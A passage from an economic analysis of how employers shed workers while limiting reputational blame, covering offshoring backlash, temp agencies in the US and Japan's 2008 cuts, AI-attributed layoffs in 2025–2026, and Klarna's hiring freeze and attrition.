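The backlash stopped some offshoring by state governments, which had to answer to voters for the contracts, but left most of it in place. Zuckerman reports that in 2006 federal auditors found a majority of states still had work done abroad for at least one of four welfare programmes. The contracts involved were worth $335 million a year, 18% of what the states spent on contracts for those programmes. These figures overstate the work done abroad, because many states counted a whole contract even if the supplier did only part of it there. The amount is still large compared with the dozens of jobs that North Carolina and Indiana paid to keep in the United States.

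There is less reason to think that private companies slowed down. The state laws did not apply to their ordinary business, and companies that wanted government contracts could look for ways round the restrictions. Faegre Drinker suggested that clients consider moving their government work into a separate company so that the rest of the business could keep using foreign labour. IBM's plans shrank, but its growth explains that at least as well as the bad publicity. Some companies may have been put off before they made any plans, but the Bureau's figures could not show this because they missed offshoring that was done quietly as well as offshoring that never happened.

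The evidence that companies changed how they described offshoring is somewhat stronger, though it depends heavily on IBM. IBM's memo predates most of the campaign, so the events of 2004 cannot have prompted it. The company must already have expected people to object, perhaps because New Jersey had discovered in 2003 that the state's own call-centre work was being done in India. Someone at IBM censored the word "offshore" for fear of a bad reputation, while the company went ahead with moving the jobs.

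Offshoring sometimes drew criticism even when it involved no layoffs. Indiana's contract with Tata was for a computer upgrade, and 65 Indian workers would have come to the state on temporary visas to do it alongside 18 local people. Critics objected to who would get the new work, and the governor cancelled the contract once its details became public. The contract was easy to criticize because taxpayers were paying for it and the agency involved helped unemployed people in Indiana find jobs. A private company that hired its next 65 programmers in India would have had no public contract for a newspaper to find.

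## Temporary workers in American factories and in Japan's 2008 recession

Companies can also avoid layoffs by using workers employed by a temporary help agency. The agency recruits and pays the workers and sends them to client companies, whose managers direct their work, often alongside permanent staff. When a client no longer needs a worker, it ends the assignment. The agency may have no other work to offer, but the client has not laid anyone off. *Outsourcing at Will* (Autor 2003) quotes someone at a manufacturing plant who said "You just end the assignment" when explaining how easily the plant got rid of troublesome temps.

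Agencies charge a markup for this convenience, which Autor puts at 40–50% of the wage, though part of it covers payroll taxes and recruitment that the client would otherwise pay for. Suppose a temp costs a factory $6,000 a year more than an employee would, and dismissing an employee costs $20,000. The temp is cheaper if the job has more than a 30% chance of ending in any given year. If a dismissal also costs the factory $20,000 in lost reputation, that threshold falls to 15%. Fear of blame can therefore lead a company to use temps for fairly stable jobs, much as it led some French companies to use fixed-term contracts near their headquarters.

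In recessions, American companies cut temps first. Temp agencies accounted for less than 2% of American employment in the early 2000s but more than a quarter of the jobs lost between 2001 and 2003, according to *The expanding role of temporary help services from 1990 to 2008* (Luo, Mann and Holden, 2010). During 2008, temporary employment fell by about 19% and total employment by 2.3%, probably in part because many temps worked in manufacturing, which recessions hit hard.

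### When American courts made dismissals riskier

Companies also use temps to cover absences and busy periods, so the popularity of temps does not prove that companies want to avoid dismissing people. Autor isolated that motive by studying a change in American law. Under the traditional rule of employment at will, an employer could dismiss anyone at any time for any reason. Between 1973 and 1995, 46 states recognised exceptions, nearly all through court rulings. Temporary help employment grew by 11% a year from 1979 to 1995, more than five times as fast as employment overall.

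The implied contract was the exception that gave employers a reason to use temps. In 1980 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled for a man whom the health insurer Blue Cross had dismissed. The court relied on Blue Cross's personnel handbook, which said the company dismissed people only for just cause. A Californian court decided the next year that long service and a history of promotions could also imply a right to keep a job. Employees won 52% of a sample of such cases in California, with median damages of $268,000. But no court had found a client company in breach of an implied contract for ending a temp's assignment.

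States adopted the exception in different years, so Autor could compare the growth of temporary help in states that had just adopted it with growth elsewhere. In simplified form, he estimated

ln T = δE + state effect + year effect + state trend,

where T is the number of temps in a state in a given year, and E is 1 if the state recognised the exception and 0 if it did not. The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, the year effect for national changes, and the trend for states where temporary help was already growing unusually fast. The estimate of δ was 0.137, which means about 15% more temps. When Autor allowed the effect to change over time, it reached about 22% from the fourth year after a ruling. He calculates that the rulings explain as much as 20% of the growth of temporary help between 1973 and 1995, and that they added between about 360,000 and 530,000 temps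 by 2000.

Several checks support this explanation. Temporary employment did not rise in the two years before a ruling. Two other exceptions had no clear effect. One protects people who, for example, report a crime, and the other stops employers from dismissing people to avoid paying a bonus or pension they have earned. Using temps would probably not have protected a client from either claim. The implied-contract rulings also did not clearly increase the use of other outsourced services, such as cleaning, which gained no legal advantage from them.

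The size of the effect is less certain. The margin of error around the 22% figure includes zero, though the simpler 15% estimate is statistically significant. When Autor gave more weight to larger states, the estimated effect roughly halved. Temporary help kept growing quickly after the last state adopted the exception in 1989, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

Autor studied legal risk, not reputation, but the two have the same effect in the model of French dismissals. Companies that use temps to avoid legal risk therefore probably also use them to avoid damage to their reputations.

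### Which jobs go to temps

Companies do not give every job to temps, because people who expect to leave soon have little reason to learn skills useful only to one company. Autor found that temps were rarer in occupations where more workers received training for their current jobs. One manager in an earlier study let temps take orders but would never have let them deal with dissatisfied customers. The jobs that companies can cut with the least attention are therefore mostly ones that people can learn quickly.

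Some of these jobs are also easy to automate. Office work made up most temporary employment in 1984 but only about a quarter of agency jobs in 2008. Luo and colleagues report that many firms had outsourced or eliminated jobs such as filing and data entry as they automated the work and digitised their records. A company that used temps for this work could replace them with software without laying off any of its own employees. Something similar may be happening with AI, since many of Anthropic's business customers have cut back on contractors.

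### Factory workers missing from the factory figures

Because temps count as the agency's employees, official figures for factories leave them out. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2012), in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services*, estimated how many factory workers the official figures missed. A survey of employers gave the number of agency workers in each occupation, and a household survey asked temps which industry they had been sent to. The estimate is

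agency workers in factories = Σ (agency workers in an occupation) × (share of them sent to factories).

If agencies employ 100,000 assemblers and send 85% of them to factories, for example, that adds 85,000 people to the total.

Counting agency workers raises the number of people working in factories by 2.3% in 1989 and by 9.2% in 2006. According to an earlier version of the study, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services* (2006), the number of people factories employed directly fell by 4.1% between 1989 and 2000 in official figures, but the total including agency workers rose by 1.4%.

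Outsourcing work to temps can look like automation in productivity statistics. If a factory replaces 100 employees with 100 temps and makes as many cars as before, its output per employee rises even though no work has been automated. Dey and colleagues estimate that the use of agency workers accounted for about 14% of the officially measured growth in output per factory worker between 1989 and 2000.

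In the next deep recession, factories cut temps much faster than their own staff. The figures for temps below come from Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2017), in *Manufacturers’ Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services*, and the ratios they report give the approximate number of direct employees:

| | 2007 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temps in factories | 969,000 | 672,000 | −31% |
| Factories' own employees | 13.8 million | 11.6 million | −16% |

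Temps accounted for only about 12% of the total reduction, because there were too few of them to absorb more. Factories also cut more than two million of their own jobs, through layoffs or by not replacing people who left. A buffer of temps can thus make layoffs unnecessary in a mild downturn but not in a severe one.

The same limit applies to automation. In 2015 American factories had about 97 temps for every 1,000 employees. A factory with that ratio could automate nearly 9% of its jobs at once without laying off an employee, if temps held those jobs or the employees who did could move into jobs held by temps. Attrition of 12% a year would take about nine months to reduce the workforce by the same amount.

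### Japan's cuts of 2008 and 2009

Japan had long divided its workforce more sharply than the United States. Large companies offered their regular employees long-term jobs, and most company unions admitted only them. According to *Which Side Are You On?* (Shinoda, 2009), parliament legalised agency work for a short list of occupations in 1985, allowed it in most others in 1999 and extended it to factories in 2004. Car and electronics makers could then shrink their workforces by cutting agency workers instead of regular employees.

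Japanese manufacturers cut temporary workers when exports collapsed in late 2008. By April 2009, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare knew of 207,381 non-regular workers who had lost their jobs since October or would lose them by June, according to its report on the ending of non-regular jobs, *非正規労働者の雇止め等の状況について* (2009). Of these, 132,458 were agency workers, 97% of whom worked in manufacturing. The report lists only 18,315 regular employees who lost their jobs, but it generally counted them only where at least 100 people were leaving, so the real gap was smaller. Suzuki's *２桁に上昇する派遣労働者の失業率* (2009), an analysis for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, reports that the unemployment rate among agency workers had passed 10%, while the rate among regular workers was stable.

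In the ministry's *雇用調整の対象となった派遣、請負等の状況について* (2009), a survey of the client companies, 69% said the agency workers they were cutting had typically been with them for at least a year. The cuts had little to do with automation. When the ministry asked what would happen to the work, 57% of the companies said there was less of it and they needed no replacements for the time being, and another 33% said existing staff would do it.

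When a client ended an assignment early, the worker was still legally employed by the agency but usually lost that job as well. The ministry's *労働者派遣契約の中途解除に係る対象労働者の雇用状況について* (2009) tracked 35,886 agency workers in this position. The agencies dismissed 25,792 of them and found new clients for only 2,330. Even among those with open-ended agency contracts, 77% left their jobs. The layoffs were therefore carried out by agencies that few people had heard of rather than by well-known manufacturers.

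### The tent village in Hibiya Park

Many agency workers in factories lived in dormitories and lost their rooms when they lost their jobs. In December 2008, activists and lawyers who had been helping them decided to set up a camp in Hibiya Park, in central Tokyo, a site they chose to attract the press. The camp opened on New Year's Eve, when government offices were closed for the holiday and there was usually little other news. Its name, *Toshikoshi Hakenmura*, means roughly "New Year's Eve village for dispatched workers".

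More than 500 people stayed there over six days, and nearly 1,700 volunteers helped to run the camp. It was often the top story in newspapers and on television, and politicians from every party visited. On 2 January the organisers asked the labour ministry, opposite the park, to take people in, and the ministry opened its main hall the same day. When the camp closed on 5 January, its residents marched to parliament to demand food, housing and jobs.

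The few hundred people gathered in the park drew more attention to the cuts than the 200,000 workers scattered across the country, although they made up about a quarter of one percent of the non-regular workers in the ministry's count. Of the 110,733 workers whose housing situation the ministry knew, only 2.9% had lost their homes.

However, the public was already worried about insecure work. *Dispatched and Displaced* (Assmann and Maslow, 2010) reports that television documentaries on the working poor caused a sensation in 2006 and 2007, and that a telephone hotline for temps received more than 20,000 calls in one day in December 2008. The government introduced emergency employment measures that month, before the camp opened. The camp probably added to political pressure that already existed.

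### Blame without much restraint

None of these studies tested whether the public blames a company less for cutting temps than for laying off its own staff. The Japanese case offers some indirect evidence that the public did blame companies less at first. According to Tozen Union's *Group organizing tent village for unemployed to be disbanded*, Makoto Yuasa, who led the camp's organisers, recalled that people used to blame temps for their own situation. He thought the camp had helped people see that Japan lacked a proper safety net. Yuasa had reason to emphasise the camp's success, but politicians evidently also believed that the public sympathised with the workers.

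Using an agency did not protect the manufacturers from blame for long. In December 2009 a lawyers' group published *派遣黒書* (2009), a "black book" on agency work. Its chapter titles name the client companies that workers were fighting, including Isuzu, Mazda and Nissan. In several of the disputes, workers were demanding regular jobs.

Yet the publicity did not stop the cuts. Of the job losses that the ministry could assign to a single month, which were most of them, about 69,000 came from October to December 2008 and about 106,000 from January to March 2009, after the camp had closed. Companies had probably planned some of the later cuts before New Year, and they might have made more without the outcry. But factories had lost so many orders that keeping the workers would have been very expensive. The cuts slowed sharply in the spring, perhaps because manufacturers had few temps left.

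The attention also did little to help the people in the camp. Only 13 of the 108 who answered a later survey had found jobs, according to Tozen Union's *Tent village residents still out of work*.

The political effects lasted longer. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party lost power in 2009, though voters were also angry about lost pension records and political scandals. In March 2010 the new government approved a revision of the Worker Dispatch Act that would have banned most agency work in factories by 2013. Car makers objected that they would lose flexibility. The version that parliament passed in 2012 dropped the factory ban and prohibited most agency contracts of 30 days or less. Manufacturers could therefore keep using agency workers as a buffer, despite the heavy publicity the layoffs had received.

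### Could people who were never hired become as visible?

The workers in Hibiya Park knew who had cut them and when. One of them, a 41-year-old man named Nishimura, had worked at a car factory for three years and had often heard that it would eventually make him a regular employee. On 15 December 2008 he learned that that day was his last. A graduate who cannot find work does not know which companies would have hired her if they had not stopped recruiting. If 1,000 companies each hire ten fewer graduates, 10,000 young people may be looking for work without knowing which company is responsible.

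People who lose a job offer before they start work are easier to identify, because they can name the employer and the date, as Nishimura could. In response to the crisis, the Japanese ministry decided to publish the names of companies that had cancelled contracts. Assmann and Maslow describe this as one of a set of measures called *naitei torikeshi taisaku* (*naitei torikeshi* means the withdrawal of a job offer). A company therefore risks less blame if it freezes hiring before it makes any offers.

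Young people who were never hired can still become visible as a group. The Japanese press used the name "Lost Generation" for people who had fewer opportunities during the long slump from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, when many companies cut back on long-term employment. Some of them may have ended up in Hibiya Park. *Asahi Shimbun* profiled Nishimura and two other men who had met there. The other two, aged 32 and 35, had reached working age during the slump. If companies had turned them away from regular jobs in the 1990s, a newspaper took an interest in them only about a decade later, after they had lost their temporary jobs.

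The name "Lost Generation" also refers to a period rather than an employer, so public anger over missing entry-level jobs is more likely to fall on the government or on employers in general than on any one company. That anger could still lead to new laws, but a single company has little reason to hire more graduates to prevent them, because its own hiring would hardly change the total.

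## Layoffs attributed to AI, 2025–2026

In 2025 and early 2026, some chief executives boasted about replacing people with machines, which suggests that doing so doesn't always embarrass a company. By August 2026, other companies that were cutting jobs took care to deny that AI was the reason.

### From boasting to denial

Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had helped and that he had made the cut "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*. His figures do not show how many of these workers Salesforce laid off and how many moved to other jobs there or chose to leave. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, had made similar claims for its AI assistant in 2024.

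On 26 February 2026, Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that a much smaller team using AI could "do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's shares rose 22% in after-hours trading and were still up more than 20% before the market opened the next day, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

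AI was probably not the only reason for the cuts. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). It had also made several rounds of layoffs without blaming AI, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* (2026). Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, though he said it had corrected the cause in mid-2024.

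In May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs while its chief executive described plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams. By August, other companies were distancing their layoffs from AI. Etsy, an online marketplace, said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers, cut 20% of its staff and said the decision did not rest on a belief that AI could replace humans. Microsoft had eliminated 4,800 roles in July and said AI was not replacing them. Axios notes that Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft also said AI was changing how they worked or which skills they needed. An Etsy spokesperson said the company had chosen its wording deliberately to avoid looking like "just one of the many".

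### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

The main American count of layoffs attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. It collects announcements of job cuts and records the reason each employer gives. From January to November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of 692,510 announced cuts, or 21%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total for AI since 2023, when the firm began to track it separately, was 214,218.

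The monthly figures changed abruptly. Those for May come from CME Group (2026), those for June from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and the rest from later reports and the differences between running totals:

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
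| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The employers that attributed layoffs to AI in November included the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate, whereas technology companies had dominated earlier in the year. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for their industry.

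Attributing layoffs to AI takes some judgement. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted Visa's 7% reduction, announced in July, under AI because Visa described an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing people, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put those posts in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

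The count can also include reductions that never involve a layoff, because the firm records the announced figure even when an employer spreads the cuts over several years. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Over four years without hiring, annual attrition of 5.4% would produce a 20% cut, and 8.5% would produce a 30% cut. The company might therefore reach its target largely by not replacing people who leave.

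### AI as an excuse, and AI left unnamed

A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are disappointing, may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because it makes the company look forward-thinking. Critics call this "AI washing". *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman has an interest in AI not being blamed for lost jobs, but other evidence also supports his claim.

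CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about ‘repositioning’ than ‘replacement’* (2026) reports that Gartner, which sells research and advice to employers, examined nearly 1.4 million jobs and found that AI had some connection with 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 13% in the second. Most of those layoffs were at companies cutting older parts of the business to spend more on AI, many of which were also hiring AI engineers and salespeople. Layoffs that followed from AI making staff more productive were only about 1% of the total, and most of those in the second half of the year were at two companies. The figures predate the large AI-attributed cuts of 2026, and the technology has improved since. But in October 2026 Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she still saw no mass replacement of workers in the data (*AI blamed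 for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Amazon laid off 16,000 employees in January 2026, and its chief financial officer attributed the layoffs to reducing costs while the company increased its spending on AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, told CBS News (2026) that even where AI was not replacing a job, "the money for those roles" was going to AI. Such layoffs result from investment in AI but are not automation, and the company may have to manage without the work those employees did.

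The count may also be too low, because an employer can replace people with AI and call it restructuring. Between July and August, cuts attributed to AI fell by about two-thirds, while cuts attributed to restructuring rose from 2,815 to 16,173. Some of this change reflects which industries were cutting jobs. Technology companies announced their fewest cuts of the year in August, and one restructuring accounted for nearly all of the 4,113 cuts in telecommunications, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). But some employers may also have stopped citing AI as a reason.

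Other job losses to AI may be reported as a supplier's layoffs. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with AI, the call-centre company may announce the layoffs and give the lost contract as the reason. Employers attributed 42,042 cuts to the loss of a contract in the first eight months of 2026. If the bank only stops hiring, there are no layoffs to announce.

The growth of the count is also hard to interpret because employers have changed how openly they name AI. The "possibly AI" category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only the 12 Montefiore posts in the first eight months of 2026, perhaps because employers had begun to name AI outright. Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% between 2025 and the first eleven months of 2026. Including the "possibly AI" cuts in both years reduces the increase to about 90%.

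### What investors reward

Companies have spent heavily on AI, and their investors want a return. Mark Ma, who studies business technology at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that managers can produce one quickly by cutting staff. If AI makes employees more efficient, the company should need fewer of them, and a smaller wage bill improves the accounts long before better products do. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, adds that some companies laid people off before investing, to free up money for AI.

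Yet investors do not reliably reward these layoffs. Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Share prices reacted to the layoffs with an average change close to zero, and for more than half of the layoffs the change was negative or close to zero. Farber and Hallock found a similar average for layoffs of all kinds in the 1990s, so citing AI does not seem to improve the average reaction much.

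Block was an exception, but even there it is unclear how much the mention of AI mattered. The company published its quarterly results on the same day, with adjusted profit of 65 cents a share, one cent above analysts' expectations, and revenue slightly below them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026). Such ordinary results can hardly explain a rise of more than 20% in the share price, so investors were probably responding to the layoffs or to new forecasts that reflected them. But they might have welcomed the savings whatever reason Dorsey gave. If each job cost Block $200,000 a year, for example, cutting 4,000 jobs would save $800 million annually. A better test would compare companies that made similar cuts with and without citing AI.

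Managers may still hope to repeat Block's famous share-price jump. A chief executive is more likely to have heard about it than about hundreds of announcements that had little effect.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Competition could push companies to automate even if they all foresaw the harm to themselves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and the lost sales are shared by the whole industry. Each company therefore ignores most of the damage it causes.

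Suppose there are N identical companies. Let w be the wage, s the saving from automating one job, λ the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η the share of lost wages that they make up from new jobs or benefits. Each automated job then costs the industry

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales, of which the company that automated the job loses only ℓ/N. Let k measure how quickly automation becomes harder as a company does more of it. As long as the results lie between 0 and 1, the share of jobs automated is

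- if each company decides for itself: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- if the companies together maximise their joint profit: (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose the wage is $50,000 and AI does the same work for $15,000, a saving of $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of any lost wages. Each automated job then costs the industry $17,500 in sales. With ten companies, the one that automates loses only $1,750 of that. If k is $70,000, each company automates 47.5% of its jobs, although all ten would make the most profit if each automated 25%. Compared with no automation, profit per original job would be about $2,190 higher at 25% but only about $420 higher at 47.5%. The extra automation hurts owners as well as workers.

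In the basic model, a company would automate 47.5% of its jobs whatever its rivals did. A warning about the consequences would therefore not change its decision, and an agreement to automate less would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. Neither a tax on capital income nor a universal basic income would help, because neither changes the profit from automating one more job. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. The tax on each automated job would equal the harm to other companies, which is $15,750 in this example.

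The model does not include reputation, but a reputational cost of $15,750 a year for each person laid off would have the same effect as the tax. Companies could avoid the reputational cost more easily, though. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat automating a job and laying someone off as the same thing, but a real company can wait for the worker to leave and then automate the job. It would still owe the tax, but it would escape most of the blame. The industry would still lose sales if the people it no longer hired had less to spend.

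The strength of the trap depends on how much of an industry's wages return to it as sales. People whom Block lays off do not spend half their income on payment services. If they spent 1%, each automated job would cost the industry $350 in sales, and the companies would automate almost exactly as much as was best for them jointly. A share of one half is more realistic for a large part of the economy than for a single industry. The harm then depends on many workers losing their jobs at once and not soon finding others that pay as well. The paper shows that the trap is possible but does not test whether companies are in one.

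### What staff and the public think

Most Americans expect AI to be bad for jobs. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people in August 2026, 61% said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% said more. In a Pew survey in June, 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% worried about AI putting someone in their household out of work.

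These polls measured worries about AI in general, not whether people would refuse to work for or buy from a company that had replaced its staff. Someone who fears AI may blame its makers or the government rather than the employer that uses it. Still, employers recruit many of their new staff from the under-30s, so a company that advertises how many people it has replaced may find it harder to attract them. Andy Challenger told Axios that a reputation for working hard to replace employees with software can "taint a company". His firm's clients are the companies making the cuts, so he probably hears about such worries directly.

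Existing staff have more immediate reasons to object. Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers on Glassdoor mentioned layoffs and job insecurity more often in late 2025 than in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and that more of them called executives "misaligned" or "hypocritical". Ma and colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews and found that comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Employees complained about poor training and doubted that AI made them more productive, but job security was by far their greatest concern. Their opinion of AI fell sharply when their company announced layoffs because of it.

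Employees' dislike of AI layoffs could make automation less effective. An employee who expects AI to take her job has little reason to show her manager how it could do more of her work. Ma and colleagues found that companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive, whereas executives were optimistic about AI in earnings calls regardless of productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs are self-defeating. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that employees dislike them, because successful companies may have happier staff for other reasons.

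How customers react to AI layoffs is less clear. Consumers particularly dislike layoffs that move work abroad. They might object less when software replaces the workers, especially if it made the service cheaper or faster, but they might object more if it left them unable to reach a person.

### Regret and rehiring

Forrester, a research firm, reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. Stan reports that Forrester also expects companies to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs by hiring abroad or at much lower wages. The Gartner forecast that Woollacott reported is more modest, with 30% rehired by 2029 at a far higher cost. Both forecasts could be right if severance and recruitment cost more than the lower wages save. But both firms sell advice to employers, so they benefit when employers worry about getting such decisions wrong.

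An employer may regret a layoff because the AI could not do the work, even if the layoff did not harm the company's reputation. Some of the reversals that Forrester expects would also suit the employer. For example, a company might replace 100 American support staff with AI, find that the AI cannot do the work, and hire 100 people abroad at half the pay. It would have saved money and moved the work abroad without announcing an offshoring plan.

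### Fewer layoffs or different wording?

Reputational risk seems to have changed how companies described their layoffs more than how many people they laid off. In both May and July, employers across all industries attributed slightly more job cuts to AI than technology companies announced for all reasons combined. In September and October, technology companies announced about 16,400 cuts, but employers across all industries attributed only about 5,200 cuts to AI. The comparison is rough because other industries also cite AI and a few large announcements can dominate a month, but it suggests that technology companies stopped citing AI as a reason faster than they stopped cutting jobs.

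Etsy laid off 220 employees, whatever part AI played. But if executives had been exaggerating the role of AI to impress investors, some of the August denials may be more accurate than the earlier statements.

Companies also have more reason to change the wording than to cancel the layoff, which would mean giving up the savings. By Ma's figures, a company that leaves AI out of the announcement loses little or nothing on the stock market, on average. When Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its figures for July, Andy Challenger said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He expected companies to word their announcements even more carefully as governments began to regulate them.

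The fall in total layoffs is not good evidence that concern for reputation restrained employers. Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because the federal government had cut so many jobs in 2025. Excluding government, cuts fell 15% in the first eight months. Cuts by technology companies, which had been the most willing to cite AI as a reason, rose 16% over the eleven months. They might have risen more if companies had not worried about their reputations, but the count provides no evidence of this.

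Concern about how companies treat workers may even encourage automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that companies under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation rather than in other information technology. This fits the model of French employment contracts, in which fear of blame for dismissals makes permanent staff less attractive. But such companies may also have had expensive labour disputes, which would give them a reason to automate even if the disputes never became public.

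Reputation may still affect how quickly a company cuts jobs. Procter & Gamble, which sells to the public and has a good name to protect, openly cited AI as a reason for job cuts but gave itself until 2030 to make them. The long timetable lets it rely on people leaving instead of a sudden mass layoff. But factories and warehouses also take years to automate, so the company might have chosen the same date without a reputation to protect.

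## Klarna's hiring freeze

Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, stopped most hiring in 2023, and has since roughly halved its workforce. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, repeatedly told the press about the freeze, so Klarna is a better test of how fast attrition works than of whether a freeze goes unnoticed.

### The layoff of 2022

In May 2022 Siemiatkowski told staff in a recorded video that Klarna would lay off about 10% of them. Many employees had to wait to learn whether they would lose their jobs, and critics called the video cold. He drew more criticism when he shared a public list of people who had been laid off, which he hoped would help them find new jobs. Much of the anger was about how Klarna handled the layoff, so a more considerate one might have done less damage.

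Siemiatkowski blamed the layoff on the war in Ukraine, inflation and a worsening economy; AI had nothing to do with it. Klarna's valuation fell from a peak of $46 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion that July, mostly because interest rates were rising and the company was losing money. Because these problems coincided with the layoff, nobody can say how much the layoff itself hurt Klarna's standing with investors or recruits.

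### Does attrition account for the fall?

Klarna stopped hiring in September 2023, according to Verdict. A spokesperson told ITPro (*Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*) that the freeze covered several departments but not engineering. Fortune (2024) quotes Siemiatkowski describing the approach: "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out."

He has repeatedly put natural attrition at about 20% a year. The table compares Klarna's actual headcount with what 20% annual attrition would have left if the company had hired nobody after the end of 2022. The year-end figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Klarna's filing to sell shares, as reported by Banking Dive. The last figure comes from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, and the figures between those come from Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)*.

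| Date | Employees | Expected with 20% attrition and no hiring |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 5,527 | 5,527 |
| December 2023 | 4,352 | 4,422 |
| December 2024 | 3,422 | 3,537 |
| March 2025 | 3,225 | 3,345 |
| June 2025 | 3,098 | 3,164 |
| September 2025 | 2,907 | 2,992 |
| December 2025 | 2,795 | 2,830 |

The fall in Klarna's headcount matches normal attrition almost too closely. Headcount fell by 21% in 2023, although Klarna says it was still hiring until September. Either it had already stopped replacing most leavers, or more people left that year than normal attrition would explain. In 2024, with the freeze in force all year, headcount fell by 930, while attrition of 20% would account for 870. If Klarna was also recruiting engineers, more than 930 people must have left.

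Part of the difference may come from Klarna's sale of its online checkout business to Kustom on 1 October 2024 (Kustom, 2025). Any staff who moved with the business would have left Klarna's headcount without quitting or being dismissed. Siemiatkowski said in December 2024 that the fall in headcount over the previous year was "mostly" due to attrition (Fortune, 2024).

The figures for 2025 are easier to check. Klarna's annual report lists 740 departures, or 22% of the workforce at the start of the year. Headcount fell by less than that, so the company must have hired roughly 110 to 170 people, depending on which of the report's two starting figures one uses. This fits Siemiatkowski's remark in Raptor Group's *Klarna has 3,000 employees* that Klarna still hires somebody "here and there". In mid-2025 he also said, in Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first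 future*, that the company was shrinking by 10 to 15 people a week, which fits the year's average of 12.

So attrition can plausibly account for nearly all of the fall since the freeze began. But the annual report does not separate people who quit from people Klarna dismissed, so some of the 740 may have left unwillingly. Klarna does not seem to have replaced them with consultants, whose number also fell, from 419 to 354.

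The freeze has made Klarna's workforce older. During 2025 the number of employees aged 30 or under fell 39%, from 775 to 474, while the number aged 31 to 50 fell 13%. Some of the younger group turned 31, but in an ordinary year new recruits would have taken their places.

### Slower than it could be

Attrition removes a share of the people who remain, so the same rate removes fewer people each year. Klarna's headcount fell by 1,175 in 2023, 930 in 2024 and 627 in 2025. *Klarna on track to halve its workforce with AI*, a 2024 press release from the research firm FXC Intelligence, forecast that Klarna would have 2,000 employees by the end of 2025 if it kept cutting at the same pace, but the company still had almost 2,800 at that point.

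Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall from about 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, and foresaw no layoffs. That is surprisingly slow, because with 20% annual attrition and no hiring, Klarna would shrink from 3,000 people to 2,000 in 1.8 years, before the end of 2027. To take until 2030, it would have to replace about half of the people who leave, or attrition would have to halve.

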